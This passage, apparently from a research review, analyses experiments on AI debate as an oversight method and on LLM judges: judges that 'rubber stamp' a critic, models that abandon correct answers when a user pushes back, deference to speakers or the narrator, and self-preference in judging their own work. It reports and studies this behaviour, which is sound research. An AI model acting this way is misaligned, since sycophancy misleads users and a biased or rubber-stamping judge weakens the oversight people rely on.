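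A defence and a critic affected Claude Opus 4.5's verdicts differently. The proposer was right on 72 puzzles and wrong on 47. Given only the answers, the judge accepted 47 of the right ones and 19 of the wrong ones. It accepted 69 right and 33 wrong answers after the proposer's defence, and 71 right and 22 wrong after a debate. The defence lowered the judge's threshold for accepting an answer (the signal-detection criterion c fell from −0.08 to −1.13). It also made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity, d′, rose from 0.64 to 1.20), since an explanation helps a judge recognise a correct rule. After a debate, the threshold stayed low and d′ rose to about 2.3, though this figure is rough because the judge rejected only one right answer.

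One reader of the update objected that macro-F1 can favour debate just because debate makes a judge's verdicts more balanced. Elasky and colleagues replied with Youden's J, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. It is zero for any judge that guesses. All five gains over consultancy remained on this measure.

### Rebuttals and checking

Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the critic's opening speech. The next table compares opening-only debate with full debate on the same problems and shows how many verdicts changed when the judge also saw the later speeches.

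| Judge | Problems | Accept to reject | Reject to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 120 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 119 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 976 | 14 | 22 |
| gpt-oss-20B (code) | 982 | 39 | 24 |
| Qwen3-4B (code) | 988 | 28 | 104 |

Qwen3-4B changed by far the most verdicts, but its error rate fell by only 0.2 points. It accepted a net 76 more answers, split almost evenly between right and wrong ones. The rebuttals made this judge more likely to accept an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its sensitivity stayed at about 1.4, while its threshold moved from −0.23 to −0.51.

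To find out how judges used the critic, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' written reasoning and record whether each judge had done its own checking, such as tracing the code or constructing a counterexample. Among correct verdicts, the three stronger judges had checked in 78% to 100% of cases in every format. The gpt-oss judge had checked in 67% of cases when it saw only the answer and 82% after a consultancy, but in only 16% after a critic's opening and 31% after a full debate. Qwen3-4B had checked in 61%, 67%, 25% and 53% of cases in the same four formats. No person verified the labels, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large to be explained by sampling error, given 51 to 89 transcripts per format.

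In one case, a program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the correct output was 1. The critic pointed to that input, but the gpt-oss judge accepted the program with a confidence of 0.99. In its table of checks, the judge had written that the program handled zero separately, although the program had no code to do so.

Checking doesn't always help a judge. Qwen3.5-35B once rejected a correct program that both the proposer and the critic had endorsed, on the grounds that one line would overwrite the wrong entry in a list, although the line before it prevented this.

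The stronger judges may also have relied on the critic more than their written checks suggest. In the original experiments, the judge's macro-F1 ended within 3 points of the critic's on the pairings where debate helped. In the update, Qwen3.5-35B's recall, a measure of how many cases it gets right, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. This gap overstates the judge's dependence, because problems that fool the critic are probably harder for everyone. Still, Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, despite instructions to verify the answer themselves.

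If so, a developer who trusts the critic could use its verdict and skip the judge. Debate is meant for cases where nobody can trust either side. This experiment didn't test those cases, because the critic was free to agree and the rules rewarded it for being right. The same reader described the format as a grader with extra scaffolding rather than an adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that it isn't adversarial and plan to test the adversarial form in training.

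The judge's instructions also affected the size of debate's advantage. The original code prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to trace the program itself. Removing those passages raised Qwen3.5-35B's score after a consultancy from 69.2 to 77.4 but hardly changed its score after a debate, so debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. About half of the original lead therefore came from a prompt that made the judge too suspicious of a lone proposer. Replacing the judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B reduced the lead to 3.3 points, and making both changes reduced it to 1.9, which could be chance.

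The simpler prompt, however, lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in all four formats, partly because the share of unreadable verdicts after debates rose from under 1% to 13%.

### Judges who begin with a wrong belief

The critic in those experiments supplied analysis that the judge had not done. Carro and colleagues instead tested whether debate can correct a judge who already believes something false. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten subjects such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Each false statement follows from a more general false belief. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic passenger aircraft have never worked will probably also think that the United States only funded exploratory research on them in the 1970s, when in fact it banned supersonic passenger flights. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds, each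 defending one statement, and the judge chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

The human judges reported their own general beliefs. The model judges received theirs in the system message, half of them a true belief and half a false one. The table shows the percentage of judges who chose the true statement before and after the debate.

| Judge | False general belief | True general belief |
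|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0 → 44.4 | 61.7 → 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5 → 20.2 | 97.0 → 100 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 → 26.8 | 89.9 → 94.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1 → 7.6 | 99.0 → 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1 → 8.1 | 91.4 → 93.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7 → 5.6 | 86.4 → 99.5 |

Across both groups, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. Of the 92 people, 19 moved from the false statement to the true one and 4 moved the other way. Among the 45 who began with the false belief, 13 moved to the true statement and 2 moved away from it, but more than half of the 45 still ended up wrong. In a separate group of 80 people who read a consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, yet average confidence rose by 16 points, more than after a debate.

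The comparison between debate and consultancy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the debate group started 10 points lower and had more room to improve. After reading, the two groups were 9 points apart. A gap that large between groups of this size would arise by chance about one time in four. The rise within the debate group is much better supported.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o corrected some false starting views, Gemini 3 Flash barely moved, and GPT-5.2 moved further towards whichever belief it had been given. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 16.7 points, not far short of the 24.4 points people gained, so the paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, overstates the contrast.

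The people and the models also had different tasks. The system message instructed each model to respond authentically from the perspective of its assigned belief. The judging prompt then instructed it to take that belief into account, but allowed it to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to the false statement may have been following its assigned role rather than failing to understand the argument. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the two instructions may conflict.

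Without an assigned belief, most of the models usually answered correctly before reading the debate. The five in the table started with accuracies between 85% and 93%, and only GPT-5.2's change, from 84.8% to 90.4%, was clearly more than chance. Because these judges had so little room to improve, their results provide little evidence of how well debate informs a judge.

Consultancy had a different effect on Claude Sonnet 4, lowering its accuracy from 92% to 75% when it had the true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% when it had the false one. The consultant argued for the true statement half the time, so a judge that sometimes adopts whatever the consultant says will drift towards 50% accuracy from either direction, even if the consultant gives it no evidence.

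### Voting and discussion among judges

Carro and colleagues also combined judges' verdicts by taking the majority vote in 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised both figures slightly, to 45.8% and 65.3%. Discussion among judges did not improve accuracy. Of the 127 people who also discussed the debate with other judges, 63.0% were right before the discussion and 62.2% after it, although it made them more confident.

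In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs, voting raised accuracy from 50.5% to 53.8%, which could be due to chance. When panels discussed the debate without having to agree, accuracy stayed at about 50%. When they had to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after the discussion. However, 4.1% of panels failed to agree and were counted as wrong, which could account for much of the fall.

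Judges also switched sides under pressure to conform. In panels that had to agree, judges in the minority switched 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. Discussion did improve the results of panels whose seven judges ran on different models and had different invented backgrounds, from 58.3% to 64.3%. The experiment can't show whether the models or the backgrounds caused the improvement.

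### Who speaks first

The same experiments show a clear format effect. Carro and colleagues showed each debate in two versions, one with the true side's arguments first and one with them second. With no assigned belief, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%.

When the true side came second, Gemma was right 27.3% of the time and chose the first side the other 72.7%. It picked the first side about seven times in ten whichever side was right, so the arguments did not help it tell which side was true. Before reading any arguments, it had been right 72.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, with assigned beliefs, showed no reliable effect of order.

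*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) finds the same preference for the first speaker. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider, at 75% and 32%, in 72 cases where the experimenters had not planted a bias in the debate.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models decide legal disputes and found a significant preference for one position in eight of them. Swapping the parties also changed individual outcomes more than that preference explains. The study compared these changes with how consistently each model answered when it saw no arguments. Rerunning each model on the same arguments in the same order would be a better baseline, because a long transcript may itself make verdicts less stable.

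The preferred position can vary. In their earlier study of debaters' beliefs, Carro and colleagues found that the judge favoured the second speaker. Those debates were sequential, so the second speaker could read the first speaker's argument and answer it. Part of the advantage therefore came from what the second speaker said, and a judge can reasonably reward a good reply. In simultaneous debates neither side has this advantage, so a preference for one position is harder to justify.

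Speaking first can also give a model more influence when several models discuss a question without a judge. *When Order Matters* (2026) grouped one strong model with two weaker ones. When the strong model spoke last, it had less influence and the group was less accurate.

Elasky and colleagues always placed the critic second when both sides spoke at once, so their results can't rule out that the critic benefited from having the last word. However, the nearly identical scores without rebuttals suggest that later speeches mattered little. Showing each transcript in both orders balances the effect only in the average, and averaging doesn't help with a judge like Gemma, whose verdicts are uninformative in either order.

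### Whether a judge can keep to the transcript

Experimenters often want the verdict to rest on the arguments alone. Carro and colleagues told their model judges to use only the assigned belief and the debate, not general knowledge. Judges can follow such an instruction surprisingly well. Before reading any debate, GPT-5.2 chose the true statement 85% of the time when it had no assigned belief and 17% of the time when it had a false one.

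After reading the same debates, GPT-5.2 was right 99.5% of the time when assigned the true belief and 5.6% of the time when assigned the false one. So the assigned belief, rather than the arguments, decided nearly every verdict. But the prompt had asked the judge to take the belief into account, so this result can't show what a judge would do if told to set all its beliefs aside.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had no assigned belief, tended to choose the same side whichever models argued for it, as described in the previous section. This suggests that it may have made up its mind beforehand. Carro and colleagues leave open how far a judge's own beliefs affect even its ratings of specific qualities, such as clarity.

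Some prompts expect the judge to use its own knowledge. The judge prompt in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tells the judge to ignore persuasive language but lets a mathematical solution rely on well-known undergraduate facts. A solution that cites an advanced result without proof counts as wrong, because the debater might have invented the result. Using this knowledge is sensible for catching errors, since a judge that knew no mathematics could not check anything, but a correct verdict may then depend as much on what the judge already knew as on the debate.

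Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the evidence, because a judge that has never seen the story can't answer from memory. For questions about the real world, an experimenter could replace the names and facts in a transcript with invented ones and leave the reasoning intact. If the verdicts changed, the judge had been using outside knowledge. Asking the judge for its answer before the debate is simpler and shows how much it already knew, but not whether it ignored that knowledge while reading.

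### Scoring a single speech

A judge can also score how good a speech is without deciding who is right. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared 23 models with human raters on 631 opening speeches, each scored by about 15 people. The models ranked the speeches much as people did, but their scores were lower and more spread out. Such a model could therefore be more reliable for picking the better of two speeches than for applying a pass mark based on human scores.

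Only 152 of the speeches were by human debaters, and the models gave most of their low scores to the machine-written ones. Their harshness therefore mainly reflects how they judge synthetic text, much of it from older systems. These were also single speeches with no reply, so a model that judges them well could still miss that one debater never answered the other's main point.

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) had models read debates from an online encyclopedia of arguments and rank every argument by strength, then compared their rankings with those from a formal theory of how arguments support and attack one another. With a plain instruction, the models did best on short arguments, and their performance also depended on where an argument appeared in the debate. Adding worked examples and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced both effects.

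## Replying to a challenger, comparing two answers, and judging a speaker

A model judging a debate weighs an argument it has no part in, but in an ordinary chat it often has to weigh a user's objection to its own answer. In both cases it must choose between two conflicting answers. The user's objection may also trigger sycophancy, which means giving way to a person's stated or apparent view without good reason.

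### One argument as a rebuttal and as a rival answer

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether models accept an argument more readily when a user makes it. They took 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five sets, which covered everyday knowledge, logic, medicine and academic subjects. Eight models answered the questions with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers then paired each model's answer with a conflicting answer from another model, choosing a correct one whenever the first answer was wrong. The first answer was right in half the pairs for six of the models, and in slightly fewer for the other two.

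In the rebuttal condition, the model's first answer stays in the conversation. The next user turn contains the rival's full reasoning and a request to assess it and choose a final answer. In the judge condition, the same model sees the question and both answers in a single prompt and decides which is correct. The prompt doesn't mention that the model wrote one of the answers.

The table shows how often each model adopted the rival answer, in percent. It also shows the net correction, which is the adoption rate when the model's first answer was wrong minus the rate when it was right.

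| Model | Adopted as rebuttal | Adopted as judge | Net correction, rebuttal | Net correction, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.5 | 31.7 | 18.1 | 18.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2 | 26.5 | 25.5 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4 | 28.0 | 27.3 | 23.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6 | 66.1 | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6 | 46.1 | 19.8 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0 | 56.5 | 11.3 | 26.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1 | 40.6 | 31.0 | 29.9 |
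| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9 | 53.4 | 22.4 | 35.8 |
| Average | 56.1 | 43.6 | 21.1 | 24.6 |

Seven of the eight models adopted the rival answer more often when it was presented as a rebuttal, though the difference could be due to chance for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 mini. The exception, GPT-4o mini, adopted it more often when acting as a judge. The three Llama models account for most of the average difference. Their adoption rate was 26 percentage points higher after a rebuttal, compared with 4 points higher for the other five models.

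Kim and Khashabi conclude that the judge format corrects errors most reliably, but its advantage comes from Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout. Without those two models, the average net correction is about the same in the judge and rebuttal formats. The gain in accuracy is also smaller than the net correction. When half the first answers are right, accuracy rises by half the net correction, or about 11 points after a rebuttal and 12 in the judge format.

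The two prompts also differed in that the judge had to analyse both lines of reasoning before answering, while the model facing a rebuttal had to reply with just a letter. A model that can't write out its reasoning may give in more easily, regardless of who is objecting. A fairer test would ask for the same analysis in both conditions and show the judge each pair in both orders, which Kim and Khashabi do not report doing.

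### How the user words the objection

The researchers also tried five other rebuttals. Two kept the formal request to assess the rival's reasoning, but one cut half of that reasoning and the other cut all of it. The other three imitated casual remarks by a user. The table gives average adoption rates in percent, with sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) calculated from those averages. A low threshold means the model readily accepts the rival answer.

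| How the rival answer arrives | First answer right | First answer wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, for a judge | 31.1 | 55.7 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Formal, full reasoning | 45.2 | 66.4 | 0.54 | −0.15 |
| Formal, half the reasoning | 34.3 | 51.9 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Formal, answer only | 16.4 | 31.7 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5 | 64.5 | 0.56 | −0.09 |
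| A remark on the step where the two answers part | 38.1 | 58.8 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7 | 92.9 | 0.77 | −1.08 |

Models adopted the rival answer 84.5% of the time when the user casually asserted it, and 24.1% of the time when a formal request gave the same letter. These prompts differ in their instructions as well as their tone. The formal one told the model to take its own earlier analysis into account and to reply with only a letter, while the casual one gave no instructions. The casual prompt's wording, "should be", can also suggest that the user has the answer key.

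Overall, the wording of the objection changed the threshold far more than the sensitivity. Kim and Khashabi argue that the blunt assertion made models change right and wrong answers indiscriminately. That fits Llama 3.3 70B, which gave up 97.5% of its right answers and 97.8% of its wrong ones. But DeepSeek V3 gave up 69.5% of its right answers and 97.2% of its wrong ones, so it distinguished between them better than it had as a judge, perhaps partly because it could write more than a letter. Even so, a user who bluntly asserted a wrong answer would usually have got DeepSeek to abandon a right one.

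The quality of the reasoning also mattered. For 319 of the full rebuttals, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a separate model, scored the rebuttal and the tested model's own reasoning on a 25-point scale. On average, the rebuttal scored 0.9 points higher when the tested model changed its answer, and the model's own reasoning scored 2.6 points higher when it kept its answer. Models therefore responded partly to the quality of the argument and partly to how it was presented.

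All eight models date from July 2024 to April 2025. Nogueira and colleagues found that newer assistants varied widely in their tendency to side with a user. Their conversations did not include a side-by-side judgement for comparison, so we can't tell how much of that tendency came from the model's place in the conversation.

### From "this statement" to "this speaker"

A model may also be asked to judge a conversation between other people, where no user has a stake in the answer. *From Fact to Judgment* (Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür, 2025) tested this with 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. Each question has a right answer and a tempting wrong one. For a question about what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the wrong answer is that watermelons grow in your stomach.

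With the statement prompt, the model reads "The correct answer to [question] is [answer]" and judges whether the statement is correct. With the speaker prompt, the model reads a short chat in which Speaker 1 asks the question and Speaker 2 answers it, and the model then judges whether Speaker 2 is correct. Each model judged both answers to every question under both prompts.

GPT-4o mini accepted 75.1% of right answers from a speaker, compared with 60.2% of true statements. But it rejected only 67.3% of wrong answers from a speaker, compared with 80.3% of false statements. Its accuracy averaged over right and wrong cases was therefore almost the same, at 70.2% for statements and 71.2% for a speaker's answers.

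With H and F again as the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, F is what remains after the rejections and rises from 19.7% to 32.7%. Then:

- Statement: d′ = z(0.602) − z(0.197) = 0.26 + 0.85 = 1.11, and c = −(0.26 − 0.85)/2 = 0.30
- Speaker: d′ = z(0.751) − z(0.327) = 0.68 + 0.45 = 1.13, and c = −(0.68 − 0.45)/2 = −0.11

GPT-4o mini was no better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. It simply needed less evidence to call a speaker correct. The same calculation for all five models gives:

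| Model | d′, statement | d′, speaker | c, statement | c, speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.11 | 1.13 | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 1.47 | 1.48 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.33 | 1.38 | 0.04 | −0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Mistral and Gemma show the same pattern as GPT-4o mini, and chance can't explain the shift in any of the three. Llama 3.2 3B barely changed. Llama 3.1 8B was stricter when judging speakers, accepting 25.7% of their correct answers compared with 31.3% of true statements. Both Llama models were poor judges under either prompt and rejected most true claims.

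Rabbani and colleagues then challenged every correct verdict with the message "The previous answer is incorrect" and an instruction to reevaluate. Most models gave up many of these verdicts. GPT-4o mini kept only 10% of its correct verdicts on true statements and 34% of those on speakers who had answered correctly. Llama 3.1 8B kept almost none of either.

In seven of ten comparisons (five models, each with right and wrong answers), the models kept a larger share of their correct verdicts when judging a speaker. This mostly contradicts a heading in the paper, which states that conversational framing reduces robustness. The experiment challenged only correct verdicts, so every challenge was false, and the results can't show whether models gave way less readily when they were right.

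### Different subjects, different directions

Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues (2026), in *DialDefer*, extended the test to nearly 3,000 questions from nine datasets and 280 quarrels from Reddit. They call the effect dialogic deference and measure it with a score:

deference score = (H₂ − H₁) + (F₂ − F₁)

Here 1 stands for the statement prompt and 2 for the speaker prompt. The paper writes the formula in terms of accuracy, but the result is the same. A score of 30 means that the model's acceptance rate rose by 15 points on average when a speaker made the claim. A negative score means that the model became more sceptical. In percentage points, the scores were:

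| Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit quarrels | 57.9 | 31.4 | 87.1 | 68.6 |
| Advice | 12.7 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 33.0 |
| Everyday social situations | 1.3 | 26.3 | 14.0 | 39.7 |
| Common misconceptions | 3.4 | 16.8 | 26.7 | 39.7 |
| Social stereotypes | 9.0 | −5.0 | 14.0 | 40.0 |
| Invented facts | 9.3 | 11.3 | 16.7 | 23.7 |
| Plausible wrong answers | 5.0 | 5.7 | 22.0 | 28.3 |
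| Medicine | −9.6 | −22.9 | 26.2 | 6.7 |
| Competition mathematics | −46.7 | −4.3 | 36.0 | 25.3 |
| Graduate science | −53.0 | −3.0 | 26.9 | 32.8 |
| Average | −1.1 | 9.0 | 29.5 | 33.8 |

GPT-4o's average is about zero because large shifts in opposite directions cancel out, while Gemma and Qwen became more accepting on every set. Rabbani and colleagues added a fifth model in the version published in July 2026 at ACL, a language processing conference. In that version, the absolute value of the score averaged 15.9 points across models, and overall accuracy changed by less than 2 points.

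GPT-4o's extreme scores in science and mathematics come from questions on which it was only 54% to 59% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. The requested reply also put the verdict before the reasoning, so the model probably chose a verdict before working through the problem. A small change in its default guess can then alter many verdicts.

The score also depends on the exact wording of the statement prompt. On the 790 misconception questions, GPT-4o mini scores 27.9 in *From Fact to Judgment* and 16.8 in the later *DialDefer*. Its verdicts on speakers were nearly the same in both studies, but it accepted 60.2% of true statements in the first and 66.8% in the second. *DialDefer* put the statement before the question about it, while *From Fact to Judgment* put it after. A change to the model between the studies could also have contributed.

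### Quarrels from Reddit

The 280 quarrels come from a forum where people post screenshots of private messages and ask whether they are overreacting. Rabbani and colleagues rewrote each poster's account in the third person and added a claim that the other party, Speaker 1, was or was not overreacting. They used two prompts with the same account and messages. One presented the claim as a statement, and the other attributed it to Speaker 2, the poster.

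The largest scores in the study come from these quarrels, and the researchers infer that tests with short, artificial dialogues underestimate deference in real conversations. But the models may have taken "Is Speaker 2 correct?" to mean "Is Speaker 2 in the right?". Gemma accepted 74.6% of the poster's right claims and 80.4% of the wrong ones. Each quarrel has one right and one wrong claim, and the two contradict each other, so Gemma must have accepted both in at least 55% of the quarrels, which that reading of the question would explain.

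A reversed version of the test supports this reading. When the other party judged the poster, all four models became more sceptical, with scores between −57 and −69. Deference to whoever speaks would have produced positive scores in both versions. Rabbani and colleagues acknowledge that the poster's account favours the poster, but argue that their main version works against this bias. However, sympathy for the poster would make a model accept the poster's claims about the other party, as the models did.

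The study's reference answers are also uncertain. The researchers took them from the forum's top comment about the poster and assumed that if the poster was not overreacting, the other party was, but both people in a quarrel can be reasonable, or both unreasonable. This is a bigger problem for deciding which verdicts are correct than for measuring whether verdicts change.

### What the remedies gained and cost

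Rabbani and colleagues tried four remedies on Qwen2.5 7B. In one prompt, they told the model to value honesty and ignore opinions in the conversation. In another, they relabelled the speakers as AI agents and told the model that no humans were involved. For the other two, they trained the model on tens of thousands of dialogues to decide whether Speaker 2 was correct. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach it the right verdict, and preference training to teach it to favour the right verdict over the wrong one.

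| Remedy | Accuracy, nine datasets | Deference score, nine datasets | Deference score, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 29.9 | 68.6 |
| Honesty prompt | 60.0 | 4.4 | 65.0 |
| "No humans" prompt | 59.0 | 19.8 | 56.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.2 | 9.7 | 134.6 |
| Preference training | 77.4 | 23.8 | 137.9 |

The honesty prompt reduced the average score to nearly zero without improving accuracy. It mainly made the model accept fewer claims of both kinds. It also overcorrected on some subjects, with scores of −18.7 in mathematics and −10.4 in medicine. The score for everyday social situations remained at 22.7.

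Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 21 points, including a rise from 67.3% to 93.4% on the misconception questions, which were not in the training data. But on the Reddit quarrels, the fine-tuned model accepted both the right and the wrong claims at a rate of about 88%. It may have learned features of the short question-and-answer format that didn't help with longer quarrels.

The deference scores for the treated models are hard to interpret because the researchers compared them with the original model's verdicts on statements. On the stereotype questions, the fine-tuned model judged every speaker correctly but still scored 22.3. The original model had accepted 64.3% of true statements and rejected 86.7% of false ones, so perfect verdicts on speakers improved accuracy more for right answers than for wrong ones. To find out whether a remedy makes a model less sensitive to framing, researchers would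 need to apply it under both the statement and speaker prompts. The honesty prompt, for instance, might also make the model stricter with statements, leaving the gap unchanged.

### When one party is "Me"

The Reddit test removed the first person from each account. In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton instead added it to arguments between Wikipedia editors that end in a personal attack, by replacing one editor's username with "Me". They left everything the editors wrote unchanged, so the dispute was not retold from anyone's point of view.

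Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4.1 mini answered three questions about each argument: whether it ended in a personal attack, who made the attack, and whose behaviour was more problematic. For the last question, the researchers counted the attacker as the expected answer, although another editor could have behaved worse overall. The table shows the average percentage of expected answers when the models could read the attack.

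| Question | Usernames only | Attacker is "Me" | Another editor is "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there an attack? | 75.8 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| Who made it? | 78.5 | 72.0 | 78.5 |
| Whose behaviour was worse? | 66.7 | 58.5 | 70.5 |

Calling the attacker "Me" therefore made the model less likely to blame the attacker. The effect was somewhat larger when the researchers removed the attack, with blame falling from 48.2% to 38.3%. It also remained when they counted only cases where the model had recognised the attack, so failure to notice the attack doesn't explain it.

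The effect varied widely by model. With the attack visible, blame for the attacker fell by 19.6 points for Llama and 18.2 for Qwen, but by only 3.1 for Mistral and 2.1 for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini is the newest of the four, but one model is not enough evidence to conclude that the problem is fading.

The small gain when an editor other than the attacker was "Me" is mostly an artefact. With only two people arguing, the model is left with the attacker if it avoids blaming "Me". When the model was asked who made the attack, the gain was 13.1 points with two speakers, and there was no gain with six.

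Farzi and colleagues also report that 26.8% of the verdicts on blame that were initially as expected changed when the attacker became "Me". This rose to 40.6% when the attack was hidden. These figures include ordinary variation between runs, which could be considerable. On whether there had been an attack, 17.1% of the initially expected verdicts changed when the attack was hidden, although the overall rate of "yes" hardly changed.

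The researchers attribute the pattern to models favouring the narrator, particularly in subjective judgements. Another possible explanation is that the model has to answer "Me" to blame the attacker, which reads like a confession by the model. If models tend to avoid that answer, this would affect the questions about who made the attack and who behaved worse, but not the yes-or-no question, which matches the pattern in the table. Subjectivity also doesn't explain Llama's results well, since it lost more on identifying the attacker (24.1 points) than on blame. Replacing "Me" with "the user" in the answer options would help separate the two explanations.

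### Why a speaker might get the benefit of the doubt

Prompt length is the easiest explanation to dismiss. In the short dialogues, the speaker prompt is only a few words longer than the statement prompt. In the Reddit test, both prompts contain the whole conversation, yet the shift is larger.

A more serious problem is that "The correct answer to this question is X" is a stronger claim than just answering "X", because it suggests that the answer is complete and that no other would do. One misconception question asks what archaeologists spend most of their time doing. A model rejected "digging" as too simple when it was presented as a statement, but accepted it from Speaker 2 because digging is a main part of the job. A careful human judge might also hold a conversational answer to a looser standard.

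A test by Rabbani and colleagues points in the same direction. They changed the speakers' names for GPT-4o mini, starting from a deference score of 28.0. Using "Q" and "A", or names that suggested a gender or ethnicity, changed the score by at most about 5 points. Most of the effect remained even with "Q" and "A", which hardly suggest a person. The question-and-answer layout, or the strict wording of the statement it is compared with, may therefore matter more than the presence of a speaker.

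A judge could also reasonably presume that people who answer a question usually know something about it. Signal detection theory shows how large that presumption would have to be. If p is the share of claims that a judge expects to be true, it makes the fewest errors with a threshold of

c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′.

Applying this to the models' thresholds on the misconception questions gives an expected share that rises from 42% for statements to 53% for speakers for GPT-4o mini, from 30% to 48% for Mistral Small 3, and from 49% to 61% for Gemma 3 12B. The share stays at 41% for Llama 3.1 8B, so a slight loss of sensitivity would be enough to explain why that model seemed stricter with speakers. Even GPT-4o's score of −53 in science corresponds to a fall of only 8 points, from 54% to 46%, because a judge with little evidence should rely heavily on its expectations.

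These differences in expectation are modest, so a reasonable presumption could explain the shifts. But the calculation doesn't show that the models reason this way, and half the answers were right under both prompts. The presumption is also harder to defend when a user disputes the model's answer, because the model then has its own reasoning to weigh against the user's confidence.

The researchers in all these studies favour or suggest trained agreeableness as the explanation. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings, and a model can earn better ratings by agreeing. In the label test, calling the second speaker "User" left GPT-4o mini's deference score about the same, at 29.5, while calling it "LLM" reduced the score to 11.8. Rabbani and colleagues infer that models treat disagreeing with a person as worse than disagreeing with a machine. But a judge that treats language models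 as less reliable than people would produce the same result, and even at 11.8, GPT-4o mini accepted the LLM's answers more readily than plain statements.

Agreeableness may also be hard to separate from a learned presumption that the person telling the story is usually right, because training can produce both. In the Reddit sample, the forum sided with the poster in 250 of 280 quarrels. A model trained on many such discussions could learn this presumption without being rewarded for pleasing the poster.

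An experimenter could distinguish presumed competence from agreeableness by telling the judge how often Speaker 2 is right, for example 30% of the time in one condition and 70% in another. A judge that presumes competence should raise its threshold for the unreliable speaker by roughly the amount the formula gives. If it still accepted that speaker's answers more readily than the same answers presented as statements from an equally unreliable source, agreeableness would be the better explanation.

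## Judging one's own work

A model that gives other speakers the benefit of the doubt may do the same for itself. This matters because coding agents now review their own changes, and developers ask a model whether an action it has just taken was safe.

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over other models' outputs when choosing between them. This can be a matter of taste, if the model rewards the same style it writes in. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate the same work more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own, which taste can't explain because the work doesn't change.

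### Preferring one's own answers

Counting how often a judge picks its own answer is a poor test of self-preference, because a strong model's answer is often the better one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to control for quality in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. Twenty models answered 100 requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of ten, and the researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model then judged pairs that included its own answer, in both orders and without being told which model wrote each answer.

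Let ρ be the share of these pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times. For comparison, the model also judged pairs of other models' answers, with one answer in each pair designated as the target. Let ρ₀ be the share in which it chose the target both times. Then:

self-preference = ρ − ρ₀

LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score, at 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229, so it favoured other models' answers. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three scored close to zero.

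The subtraction doesn't remove general preferences for a style or length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Their formula counts every comparison pair twice, once with each answer as the target. A judge that picks the same answer in both orders therefore scores one out of two whatever its preferences, and ρ₀ is half the rate of consistent verdicts. A judge that writes and prefers long answers will still show self-preference, even if it can't recognise its own work. A score near zero doesn't mean the judge is fair, either. ρ and ρ₀ were both 0.007 for Llama 3.2 3B because it almost always chose by position.

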